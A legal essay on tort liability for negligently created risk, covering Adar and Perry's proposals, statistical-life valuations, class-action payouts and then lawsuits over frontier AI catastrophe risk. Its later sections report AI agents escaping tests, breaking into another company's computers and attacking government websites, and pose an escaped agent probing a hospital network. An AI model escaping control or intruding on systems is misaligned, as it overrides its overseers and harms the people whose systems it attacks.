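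Lawyers treat carelessness as a breach of duty whether or not it hurts anyone. Adar and Perry think it is contradictory to call conduct a breach and then allow no remedy for it. They find the contradiction in both opinions in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the best-known American case on duty. Judge Cardozo thought people owe the duty of care to particular individuals, while Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought they owe it to society. On either view, carelessness is a wrong even if it injures no one. A court could remove the contradiction by abolishing the duty, but people would then be free to be careless as long as they paid for any damage. Abolishing the requirement to prove harm instead would also bring negligence into line with trespass, libel and breach of contract.

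The best reply is that there may be a duty not to injure *carelessly*, which a person breaks only by being careless and injuring somebody. There is no duty simply not to injure, since a surgeon who takes every care and still loses the patient has broken no duty. A rule against winning by cheating works in the same way, since a cheat who loses has not broken it. Such a duty is not contradictory, even if "breach" is a misleading name for the carelessness alone. The coherence argument therefore shows that the law uses confusing language, but not that the law must change.

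Adar and Perry think a careless person wrongs someone he puts at risk, even if she never finds out, because he breaks a duty to her, unfairly takes more freedom than he allows her, and threatens interests as important as her life. They think each reason is enough on its own. They add that a risk often has other effects before anyone is hurt, such as fear, spending on precautions and lower property prices.

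Goldberg and Zipursky object that people need some room to act without fear of being sued. Adar and Perry answer that the standard of care already allows for freedom, because it forbids only unreasonable risks. However, even conscientious people have lapses. A driver who loses concentration once a week, and endangers ten people each time, would commit 520 torts a year. The standard of care requires her to pay attention, but it doesn't follow that all 520 people should be able to sue her. Adar and Perry expect few such claims because most people never learn that they were in danger. That is probably true, but it is awkward to defend a right on the grounds that few people will know they can use it.

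On efficiency grounds, Adar and Perry see no reason for a court to wait for an accident if it can tell in advance that a precaution would cost less than the accidents it prevents. The threat of later damages often fails to deter companies, because they misjudge risks, carry insurance or have too little money to pay.

Judge Easterbrook's objection in the Firestone tyre case was that a company would pay twice if people could sue both for the risk and for the injury. Suppose a $60 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100. A company that leaves it out expects to pay

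- $100 if only injured people can sue
- $199 if everyone can sue for the risk, and courts deduct that payment from any later damages
- $200 if everyone can sue for the risk and courts deduct nothing

Adar and Perry point out that a company that spends the $60 is not negligent and owes nothing in any of these cases, so it has no reason to spend more, however large the penalty for carelessness. Easterbrook's argument works against strict liability, under which even careful companies pay.

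They concede that it also works if courts make mistakes. Suppose a precaution costs $150 and would prevent an expected loss of $100. A company could reasonably skip it, but a jury might wrongly find the company negligent. If the company expects to pay $100 in damages, it will still skip the precaution, but if it expects to pay $200, it will waste $150 on it. Such mistakes seem more likely before an accident, when there is less evidence of how dangerous the activity was.

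The cost of the lawsuits is another serious difficulty. If a risk is 1%, a hundred people could sue for every one who is eventually hurt. Adar and Perry would combine these claims and let each person sue only once, either for the risk or for the injury. This would prevent double payment, but they admit it may seem harsh. A worker who sued over his exposure could not sue again if he later developed cancer, and many courts created the separate-disease rule to avoid that result.

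### What an uninjured claimant would receive

Because Adar and Perry reserve compensation for people who have suffered a loss, they need other remedies. Suppose the boiler fitter had skipped a $200 safety test, and keep the expected loss at $500,000:

| Remedy | What the fitter would face | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | An order to test and repair the boiler | The danger continues and he can still remove it |
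| Nominal damages | A token sum, such as $1 | The claimant wants a court to recognize the wrong |
| Punitive damages | A sum to punish and deter him | His conduct was outrageous, not merely careless |
| Disgorgement | The $200 he saved | He skipped the test on purpose to save money |
| Risk-based damages | About $500,000 | No existing remedy reflects the size of the risk |

Nominal damages are the easiest remedy to justify for someone who sleeps through a dangerous leak and later learns of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) that they can remedy a past violation of a constitutional right even without any other loss. But few people would sue for nominal damages alone, since the award is usually about a dollar.

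Punitive damages would give them more reason to. The same court has said that a punitive award is more likely to be constitutional if it is less than ten times the compensatory damages, which would leave almost nothing for someone who was not hurt. Adar and Perry note that the court has also compared punitive awards with the *potential* harm, so a larger sum might survive. States disagree about whether punitive damages require an actual loss. The Texas Supreme Court required one in 1934, while Wisconsin's allowed punitive damages on top of a nominal award in 1997.

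Disgorgement raises Justice Brown's question of who should get the money. If the leak endangered 40 residents, each could get $5, or the first to sue could take all $200. The sum is also too small to deter a fitter who expects to get away with it most of the time.

Risk-based damages would discourage him, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Adar and Perry deny that the risk is a harm, yet a court that treated it as one would award the same sum. They classify the payment as non-compensatory, but the sleeper would still receive $500,000 for a night in which she lost nothing.

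Injunctions are the strongest part of the proposal. Adar and Perry found no American law review article about using them in negligence cases, which they attribute to the harm requirement. A court can already order a defendant to prevent a future injury, but usually only if the injury is highly probable. Adar and Perry would have courts presume in favour of an order whenever carelessness threatens people's safety and a simple, effective precaution is available. Under that rule, if the woman had woken up and smelled gas, and the fitter had refused to come back, a judge could order the $200 test without deciding whether a 10% chance of death had already harmed her.

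## How could damages work when a whole population shares a tiny risk?

The careless boiler fitter endangered one woman, or at most the residents of one building. A company that sells a faulty battery to everybody in a country may expose each of them to a tiny risk. Proportional damages, which multiply the added probability of harm by the damages for the full harm, would give each person very little but cost the company a great deal in total. To calculate them for a risk of death, a court needs a monetary figure for the loss of a life.

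### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies need a similar figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their own risk of dying. Much of the evidence comes from people's choices of jobs and products, in which safety is a significant factor, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death in return for $1,300 more a year. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive an extra $13 million, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million.

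The current US value of a statistical life for transport projects is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) attributes the increase to rising prices and real incomes. PolicyRisk reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult value in 2024, then returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026.

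Wages are imperfect evidence. Workers may not know how dangerous a job is, and people with few other options may accept less than they think the risk is worth.

The $13 million figure works only for small risks spread over many people, so it suits a danger that a whole population shares. It is not the price of a particular person's life. None of the 10,000 workers agreed to die for $13 million, and somebody who accepts $1,300 for a 1-in-10,000 risk would not accept $6.5 million for a 50% risk. If one of the workers were trapped in a mine, nobody would stop the rescue because its cost had reached $13 million.

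### Independent and common risks

Suppose a company's carelessness adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of the 340 million people in the United States. At $13 million a life, it would owe each person $13, or $4.42 billion in total. At the Department of Transportation's current value for a life, the total would be about $4.83 billion.

The company might have sold everyone a battery that has a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire and killing its owner. These risks are independent, because one fire does not make another more likely. The company might instead run a laboratory that has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a germ that kills the entire population. This is a common risk, because either everyone dies or no one does.

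| | Batteries | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 340 | 340 |
| What will probably happen | Between about 300 and 380 deaths | No deaths |
| Worst realistic outcome | Slightly more than 380 deaths | 340 million deaths |
| Claims if people must wait for harm | About 340 | Almost certainly none |
| Proportional damages at exposure | $4.42 billion | $4.42 billion |

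The present-injury rule works fairly well for the batteries. About 340 families can sue, and they can prove the cause if investigators find the burnt battery. If each receives $13 million, the company pays the same $4.42 billion, but the money goes to the people who suffered the loss. They would probably receive less, because American courts usually base damages for a death on what the survivors have lost, such as the victim's income. If awards averaged $4 million, the company would pay $1.36 billion. So if a court used the value of a statistical life only for claims at exposure, the company would pay more for the risk of death than for the deaths.

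If the laboratory is liable only after harm occurs, it is in almost the same position as if it had no liability. There is a 99.9999% chance that nobody will ever have a claim. If the germ escapes, the loss is $4.42 quadrillion and nobody is left to sue. Even if somebody could sue, a company with $100 billion in assets could lose only those assets, so a one-in-a-million risk has an expected cost to the company of $100,000. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on containment, although spending up to $4.42 billion to remove the danger would be worthwhile for the public.

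### What the $13 leaves out

The calculation counts only people alive now. That makes little difference for the batteries, because 340 deaths barely change the size of later generations. The germ would prevent all later generations from being born. If another 340 million people would otherwise have been born over the following century, counting their lives equally would double the total to $8.84 billion, and including later centuries would raise it further. Tort law has no obvious way to count these people, since a person who has not been conceived cannot be a claimant. Economists usually discount future money, and they would have to decide whether to discount future lives too. At 3% a year, a life a century from now would count for about a nineteenth of a present one.

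The calculation also counts 340 separate deaths as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying. Each person's risk of death is the same in both cases, so $13 may be the right price for that risk alone. But the germ would also kill a person's family, destroy her country's institutions and leave no one to rebuild them, so she might reasonably pay more to prevent it. A court could multiply the award to reflect this, but it would have no good way to choose between doubling it and multiplying it by 100. A legislature would have the same difficulty, but it could settle the number by a vote.

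The activity may also benefit the people it endangers. Suppose the laboratory develops vaccines that will save 500 lives. A court should hesitate to subtract those lives from the 340 expected deaths, because the laboratory could probably have developed the same vaccines with better seals. The benefit should count only if providing it required taking the risk, in which case the company may not have been careless.

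Disagreement about the probability is the most serious problem in practice. Suppose three equally qualified experts put the chance of a fatal escape at one in 10 million, one in a million and one in 100,000. The company would owe $442 million, $4.42 billion or $44.2 billion, respectively. A court that chose the middle estimate would award $4.42 billion, while one that averaged the three would award about $16.4 billion, nearly all of it because of the highest estimate. With the batteries, the number of deaths would soon show which estimate was right, because the three imply 34, 340 and 3,400 deaths. But the court would learn almost nothing about the laboratory from a century without an escape. Even if the chance of a fatal escape were one in 100,000 every year, the chance of going 100 years without one would be about 99.9%.

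### Getting $13 to 340 million people

The usual way to combine small claims is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Most members of a large class never collect anything. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, covered 149 settlements. In the median case that required people to file a claim, 9% of those notified did so. Weighting the cases by the number of people notified reduced the figure to 4%, which suggests that a smaller share of people file claims in bigger cases.

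Facebook's $725 million settlement of privacy claims is close in scale to the example. According to the law firm Miller Shah, the claimants' lawyers estimated that it covered between 250 million and 280 million people, so the fund contained less than $3 for each. People submitted about 28 million claims, equal to 10% to 11% of the number eligible, and the administrator had validated about 17 million when payments began. We Got This Covered's *Facebook starts paying out $725 million to users in largest data privacy* reports nearly $4 million in administrative costs and $180 million in lawyers' fees. If those figures are right, each claim cost about 14 cents to process, and the lawyers received about a quarter of the fund. The Express Tribune (2025) estimated the average payment at around $30.

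If lawyers also took a quarter of the $4.42 billion, about $3.3 billion would remain. With a 4% claim rate, 13.6 million people would receive roughly $244 each for a risk worth $13, and the other 326 million would receive nothing. Automatic payment is fairer, since 67% of recipients cash their cheques when the FTC has a reliable customer list and posts them without requiring a claim. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, argues that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible for this reason. But no company has a list of everybody in the country, and sending everybody a payment at $1 each would cost another $340 million.

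When each person's share would be very small, courts have sometimes allowed the parties to give the money to charity instead, an arrangement known as *cy pres*. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a claim that it had passed users' search terms to other websites. In *Gaos v. Google Inc* (2017), the Ninth Circuit approved a plan to give about $5.3 million of this to six charities and nothing to some 129 million users, because the judges thought the money could not be distributed. Kelley Drye's *Cy Pres Class Action Settlements Just Fine, Ninth Circuit Says* quotes their description of each user's share as "a paltry 4 cents".

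Two class members objected, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider standing. The parties then negotiated a $23 million settlement that did pay users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023), the class had grown to about 193 million people, of whom 2,564,682 (1.3%) filed claims and could each expect about $7. The fund was worth only 12 cents per class member, but distributing it was affordable because almost nobody claimed.

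Gifts to charity also create a conflict of interest, because lawyers can earn large fees without getting anything for their clients. Frank, one of the objectors, later asked the Supreme Court to review another Google settlement in which the lawyers would receive $3.75 million from a $13 million fund and the class would receive no money.

### Spending the money on protection

Another option is to spend the money on services for the people at risk. DuPont had contaminated the drinking water of six districts in Ohio and West Virginia with PFOA, or C8, and agreed to fund medical monitoring. Baker (2021) explains in *C8 (PFOA) Medical Monitoring Program as Component of a Class Action Settlement* that the doctors who designed the programme did not have to estimate each person's risk. All 80,000 or so class members could take part, subject mainly to age and sex limits for particular tests.

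By April 2017, only 6,678 of 99,000 potential participants had registered for the DuPont testing programme, and about 2,000 had seen a doctor (Insurance Journal, 2017). DuPont had spent about $860,000 on testing over two and a half years, while the lawyer overseeing the programme had received nearly $15 million, or about $7,500 for each person who saw a doctor. Much of the cost of running such a programme is fixed, so low participation makes it look especially wasteful. Even so, this one plainly failed to serve its purpose, since its overseer received about 17 times as much as was spent on tests.

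An *abatement fund* avoids the problem of participation because it pays to reduce the danger itself. Chemours and two related companies agreed in 2023 to pay $1.185 billion to American public water systems over PFAS, the family of persistent chemicals that includes PFOA. The parallel *Settlement Agreement Between Public Water Systems and 3M Company* (2023) is meant to address the cost of monitoring, treating and removing the chemicals. A filter at the waterworks protects everyone who drinks the water, including people who have never heard of the lawsuit. Legal fees can also take a smaller share of the money. NALFA's *Class Counsel Seek $94M in Fees in DuPont PFAS Settlement* reports a fee request of about 8% of the $1.185 billion, whereas lawyers took a quarter of the Facebook fund.

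A state can manage such a fund itself. In 2018, Minnesota settled a claim against 3M over damage to the state's natural resources for $850 million, and Johnson, Place and colleagues wrote a state report on the spending. Public management is useful when the danger comes from many places, but the legislature must protect the fund from being used to cover general budget shortfalls.

An abatement fund would work for the laboratory if engineers could make it safer, since even a partial improvement would benefit all 340 million people. But if the company can make the laboratory safer itself, an injunction would achieve the same result without a fund.

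Insurance would work much better for the batteries than for the laboratory. At a fair price, $13 buys each person $13 million of cover against a one-in-a-million risk, and the insurer can expect to pay about 340 claims from premiums of $4.42 billion. With the laboratory, the insurer would almost certainly keep all the premiums, but a disaster would kill every policyholder and leave it owing $4.42 quadrillion, which no insurer could pay.

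The cheapest option is to pay the damages to the government. The FTC (2024) says that under most of its court orders, money goes to the US Treasury when there is too little for meaningful refunds. The public then benefits through lower taxes or better services, without claim forms or cheques. But the government has no particular reason to spend the money on reducing the risk, and the exposed people may never know that anybody wronged them.

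### Should the law ignore tiny risks?

Most people would not cross the street to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, so a court might reasonably refuse to hear claims about risks that small. Both the American Law Institute's monitoring rule and the English decisions on plaques exclude trivial matters. A minimum level of risk would also exclude the claims for which expert estimates are least reliable.

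But a threshold based on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people face it. If courts disregarded risks of up to one in a million, the battery company could cause 340 deaths without owing anything when it exposed people to the risk. The threshold would treat the same risk to a village of 1,000 people identically, although the expected loss there is only $13,000. Companies could also divide a larger danger among several products, each just below the threshold.

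A threshold based on the total expected loss is therefore better. It would exclude the village, as well as a driver whose moment of inattention puts ten people at a one-in-a-million risk and who would owe $130 in total. It would include the batteries and the laboratory. To exclude claims about imaginary catastrophes, a court would also have to require a plausible explanation of how the harm could occur, as the German court did in the collider case.

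Even with a good threshold, the $13 claims could not proceed in an American federal court, because under *TransUnion* risk alone does not give a person standing to claim damages. The claimants would need either a state court that would hear them or some other loss, such as the cost of replacing the battery.

### Is the charge really a tax?

Economists have long recommended taxing harmful activities by the amount of harm they are expected to do. A $4.42 billion charge, calculated from a probability and paid to the Treasury before anyone is hurt, closely resembles such a tax. Critics can fairly say that legislatures should set taxes, because they can hear from everyone affected and set one rate for a whole industry. A jury hears about one company, and voters did not elect the lawyers who claim to represent 340 million people.

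Damages still differ from a tax if the claim is for negligence. Suppose the laboratory could remove the risk only by spending $6 billion. That is more than the expected loss, so the economists' test would not count leaving the risk in place as careless, and the company would owe no damages. Under a tax, it would still owe $4.42 billion. If removing the risk would cost $1 billion, the company would be negligent and would owe damages for doing something wrong. Under strict liability this difference disappears, and the charge is effectively a tax.

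Whether damages fit corrective justice also depends on where the money goes. Buying filters for people whose water the company polluted fits reasonably well because it repairs a wrong to particular people, but a payment to the Treasury does not. Even $13 payments to individuals may be less corrective than they appear. If the company sells something to every resident and raises its prices to cover the bill, residents fund their own payments and a quarter of the money goes to lawyers. The higher price still encourages customers to choose a safer competitor, but a tax would do that without $1.1 billion in legal fees.

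## Would catastrophe risk from frontier AI satisfy the existing claims?

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies build them. *Catastrophe risk* is the chance that one of these systems will cause or enable a disaster that kills thousands of people or more. A terrorist might use a model to design a deadly germ, criminals might use one to shut down hospitals and power stations, or a system might escape its developer's control and cause damage without anyone instructing it to.

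Suppose a healthy woman in Ohio thinks one developer is careless and wants to sue it before any disaster happens. She can try each of the claims that American courts sometimes allow without a physical injury. Most would probably fail, but for different reasons:

| Claim | What helps her | What is most likely to fail | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical monitoring | The Restatement rule does not require a toxic substance | A useful response: no medical test would detect the danger | Fails |
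| Fear | Developers' own warnings make fear more reasonable | Individual exposure | Fails |
| Raised chance of harm | The formula works for probabilities below 50% | A provable increase in risk, and a present injury | Fails |
| Overpayment | Lost money gives her standing | Proof that the danger lowers what the product is worth to her | Usually fails |
| Precaution costs | She has already spent the money | Proof that this developer's carelessness made the expense necessary | Possible in narrow cases |
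| Injunction or public nuisance | She needs no past loss if harm is close enough | Imminence, and standing for private claimants | Uncertain |

The last column is a prediction. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and the 50 states may reach different answers.

### What a developer's warnings prove

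Most of these claims require proof that the developer was careless. Claimants have an unusual source of evidence in the companies' own descriptions of the dangers. Hayes reports in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

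Developers also publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Such statements help plaintiffs most in showing foreseeability. A defendant is usually not liable for an injury it could not have foreseen, and a criminal's misuse of a product can break the chain of causation if nobody could have expected it. A company that has warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks would struggle to call one unforeseeable. But foreseeability may not be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse they could foresee.

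A claimant must identify a precaution that was worth taking, so a defendant's admission of danger does not by itself prove unreasonable conduct. A surgeon who tells a patient that one in 50 people die during an operation has not admitted negligence. Suppose a developer could test a model for another three months at a cost of $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm. If the tests would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, they would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, and skipping them would not be negligent. Skipping them would be plainly negligent if the reduction were 0.1 percentage points, because the expected loss prevented would be $10 billion. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic does not show how much the tests would reduce the risk.

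The Critical classification has the same limitation, because it describes what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone. That likelihood also depends on who can use the model and which safeguards work. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A jury could treat the classification as a sign of care, since the company looked for a danger, found it and restricted access. The evidence would be much more damaging if a company's model crossed the company's own threshold and the company then ignored the safeguards it had promised. In *Potter*, the California case about contaminated wells, Firestone's managers hurt the company's defence by letting its written waste policy lapse.

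A developer could not escape liability merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice.

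The tugboat comparison works if a claimant can name an omitted precaution equivalent to the radio, such as a filter or a locked test environment. It works less well if the only effective precaution is not to build the model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. If not building the model were the only precaution, a court would have to weigh the danger against everything the model might be good for, which is far harder than weighing it against the cost of a radio.

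Strict liability would avoid this problem. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which they identify by considering the size of the risk, whether care can reduce it, the activity's social value and how common the activity is. Few companies build frontier models, and the risks may be very large, so van der Merwe and colleagues think the category could conceivably cover building them, though they add that courts rarely extend it. Even if a court did, the woman in Ohio would still have to show harm.

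Some statements are also poor evidence of what executives believed. Several suits quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii also quoted the remark but conceded that Altman was probably joking (Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*).

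If courts treat warnings as admissions, companies have a reason to stop giving them. Kierans and colleagues argue that openness should instead benefit responsible developers, because good records of their precautions reduce their liability. They are probably right about records of precautions, but estimates of danger mostly help claimants. A company with cautious lawyers might publish its precautions but not its estimates.

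### Monitoring, fear and a raised chance of harm

In West Virginia, a monitoring claim would fail because software is not "a proven hazardous substance." A claim under the American Law Institute's rule would have a better chance, because that rule is not limited to toxic substances.

The claim would still fail because the rule requires tests that make earlier detection and treatment possible and beneficial. Asbestos fibres are already in the worker's lungs, and a scan may find a tumour while doctors can still treat it. Nothing has happened in the Ohio woman's body, and no scan can detect a germ that nobody has made or predict a power cut. She would probably also have to name a particular harm, but she cannot say whether she expects an infection, an explosion or a hospital without electricity.

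If somebody released a pathogen that a model had helped to design, people nearby might qualify for medical tests, but the disaster would already have started. Experts can look for danger earlier by testing the model itself, which might be far more useful than examining people. The Restatement rule does not cover testing a model, so a claimant who wants it done independently has to ask for an injunction.

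Her claim for fear has a different weakness, which is that she has suffered no physical impact and was never in immediate danger. She could argue that her fear is reasonable, since a warning from the product's maker is a better reason to be afraid than a rumour. But California's rule would exclude her even if the developer had acted with malice, because she has not been exposed to a toxic substance. The New Jersey cleaner who feared HIV had at least pricked herself on a lancet, while the Ohio woman can point to no such event. Every other frightened person in the country could also bring the same claim.

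Courts in Connecticut and Illinois would require her to have a present injury before she could recover for an increased risk of future harm, and she has none. Even without that requirement, she would have to show how much risk this developer's carelessness added. Suppose she has a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next decade, but would have a 9.9% chance if the developer had taken proper care. That 9.9% comes from other companies and from risks that reasonable care cannot remove. The formula for proportional damages counts only the 0.1 percentage point difference.

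Amodei's estimate does not help her measure that difference. It covers AI as a whole rather than one company's carelessness, and AI could go "really, really badly" without killing her. Experts disagree about the total risk by many percentage points, so they cannot reliably measure a tenth of a point. If they could, the difference would be worth $13,000 to her and $4.42 trillion to the whole American population, using the value of a statistical life from the earlier battery example. No developer could pay that much, and judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

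### Did subscribers pay too much?

A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has a clearer financial interest than someone who is merely afraid of it. She might argue that she would have paid less if the company had told her how dangerous its technology was.

However, a customer who cancels her chatbot subscription remains just as exposed to a bioweapon or a failure of the power grid, whereas someone who refuses to buy a car with faulty brakes avoids the danger of driving it. A selfish buyer who knew all about the catastrophe risk might therefore still pay the full $20. Some customers would refuse on principle, but it would be hard to show that the market price would have fallen.

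The public warnings also weaken this claim because they make it harder to prove that a company concealed the danger from customers, even though they help to prove that it knew of the danger. A claimant would have a stronger case with a specific false assurance, such as a claim in an advertisement that the product was safe.

If she sued over a defective product rather than a false assurance, product liability law might not apply, because courts have more often declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. And if the chatbot answered her questions properly, a judge who followed *Briehl*, which involved brakes that had not failed, would say she got what she paid for.

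### Could a hospital charge a developer for better security?

A claimant has the best chance of recovering money before a catastrophe by suing for the cost of precautions, because that is an actual expense rather than only a probability of harm. The claimant would rely on the broad reading of section 919 of the Restatement, which requires no earlier injury.

Suppose a hospital faces a 5% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $40 million. A security upgrade costing $1.2 million a year would halve that chance, saving an expected $1 million a year, so the hospital does not buy it. Then a developer carelessly releases a model that helps attackers, and the chance rises to 8%. The upgrade would now save an expected $1.6 million a year, so the hospital buys it.

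The hospital acted reasonably, and it spent the money because of the model. But it must also show that it spent the money because of the developer's *carelessness*. If a carefully protected version of the model would have raised the chance of attack to 7%, the upgrade would have saved $1.4 million. The hospital would then have bought it anyway, so the carelessness added nothing to its costs.

Competing models create a similar difficulty. If attackers could have used an equally capable model from another company, the danger would still have been about 8% without the defendant's model. Each developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others. The English exception in *Fairchild* deals with a similar problem, but only for workers who already have mesothelioma.

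The hospital might not recover the full $1.2 million. The upgrade also protects it against ordinary criminals, and that protection was already worth $1 million a year. A court that deducted this benefit would award only $200,000. The Supreme Court of Canada's refusal in *Maple Leaf* to award the cost of improvements supports such a deduction, although the case concerned shoddy goods rather than computer security.

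The economic loss rule is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a hospital cannot contract with every company whose models criminals might use. The number of claimants is more worrying. If 6,000 hospitals each bought the upgrade, they would spend $7.2 billion a year, and banks, schools and water companies could make the same claim. A safeguard built into the model might protect all of them for much less.

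A claim is easier to make if one developer's system threatens one hospital. Suppose a developer warns the hospital that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has escaped from a test and is probing its network. This closely resembles the railway fire approaching the national forest, because the source is known, the danger is immediate, and the hospital is protecting its own property. If the developer's carelessness let the agent escape, the hospital should be able to recover the cost of hiring specialists to keep the agent out. The scenario is realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Once an agent gets in, however, the owner may be able to sue over the intrusion itself instead of relying on risk.

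Spending on biological defence fits section 919 less well. A city that buys masks and air filters because AI might help someone make a pathogen is also preparing for natural epidemics. It usually cannot trace its fear to one model, and American courts often stop public bodies from recovering the cost of emergency services. A laboratory that learned of a specific plot involving a particular developer's model would have a better argument, but it would probably report the plot to the police before considering a tort claim.

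Four nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 say that dangerous AI has cost them money because they had to move staff and funds from other projects to deal with "near-daily crises", Hayes reports. The groups are not asking for reimbursement, and section 919 would not help them much if they did, because campaigners mostly spend money to protect the public rather than their own legal interests.

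The expense may still give them standing to sue, even if it is too indirect for damages. A private party can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that staff time can count as such a loss when an organization diverts it to oppose a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided that the work is separate from the lawsuit.

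### The attempts to stop development

The nonprofits' suit is one of the closest yet to a suit over AI risk alone. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want an order that forbids the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their best current model. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, among the five practices the groups call unlawful. When the article was published, the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

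The groups argue under the Unfair Competition Law that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Using that law may let the groups avoid the special-injury rule for private claims over a public nuisance. A state court is also not bound by *TransUnion*. But their case does not rest on risk alone. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they point to both future harm and past incidents, including models that escaped from tests and attacked government websites.

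Those incidents make the case stronger than the suits against the Large Hadron Collider, which rested only on disputed theories, because they show that AI systems can escape their developers' control and attack outsiders. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. A judge could more easily accept that another serious cyberattack is imminent, and the evidence for that would support an order on containment and testing better than a freeze on all AI progress.

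A freeze would also be difficult to supervise, because the judge would have to decide how to compare two models when one might be better at chemistry and worse at programming. The order would bind only the defendants. If other developers caught up within a year, the public might gain little safety and lose a year of useful products, although even a short delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make the systems safer.

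State officials have an easier route because they can sue on the public's behalf. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*). In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Such an order would give the public something like medical monitoring, except that experts would examine the model rather than the people it might harm. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

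Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has effectively agreed to such an order, because Altman and other executives have called for governments to act. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wrote that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast." The argument is not very persuasive, because a company can consistently support a rule for the whole industry and oppose an order that restrains it alone. OpenAI replied that policies should cover every company, and that it had already paused training its most capable models. The pause makes an emergency order seem less urgent, but also less burdensome for OpenAI.

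Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their cases began with allegations that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, but the states also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

Earlier suits combined catastrophe risk with more ordinary complaints. In a 2023 class action, anonymous users accused OpenAI of taking their personal data and asked for a temporary freeze because of the "catastrophic risk to humanity" (Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). A Florida woman's suit in February 2024 combined privacy claims with warnings about autonomous weapons, according to Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots*. A Hawaii man sued in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of his state until the company could show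 they were safe. OpenAI answered that AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the president.

No suit reported up to December 2026 appears to have sought damages for catastrophe risk alone. The claimants who took that risk most seriously asked for injunctions. That was sensible, because claiming damages would require them to put a monetary value on the risk.

### The American Law Institute's project

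The American Law Institute has started writing principles on civil liability for AI, but it has not promised to settle these questions. When the Institute announced the project in 2024, Wood explained in *A New Era of Legal and Ethical Considerations* that it concerns physical harms, meaning bodily injury and property damage. Its initial scope excludes copyright, defamation and privacy, though the Institute may consider other harms as the work progresses.

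Mark Geistfeld, who leads the project, has defended medical monitoring for people who are not yet ill. But the project's announced scope covers who should pay for physical harm caused by AI systems, not what those responsible owe people they have only endangered. Geistfeld thought there were too few cases for a Restatement, so the Institute is producing Principles instead. These mainly address legislatures, agencies and private organizations, but courts can also use them where there is little established law.

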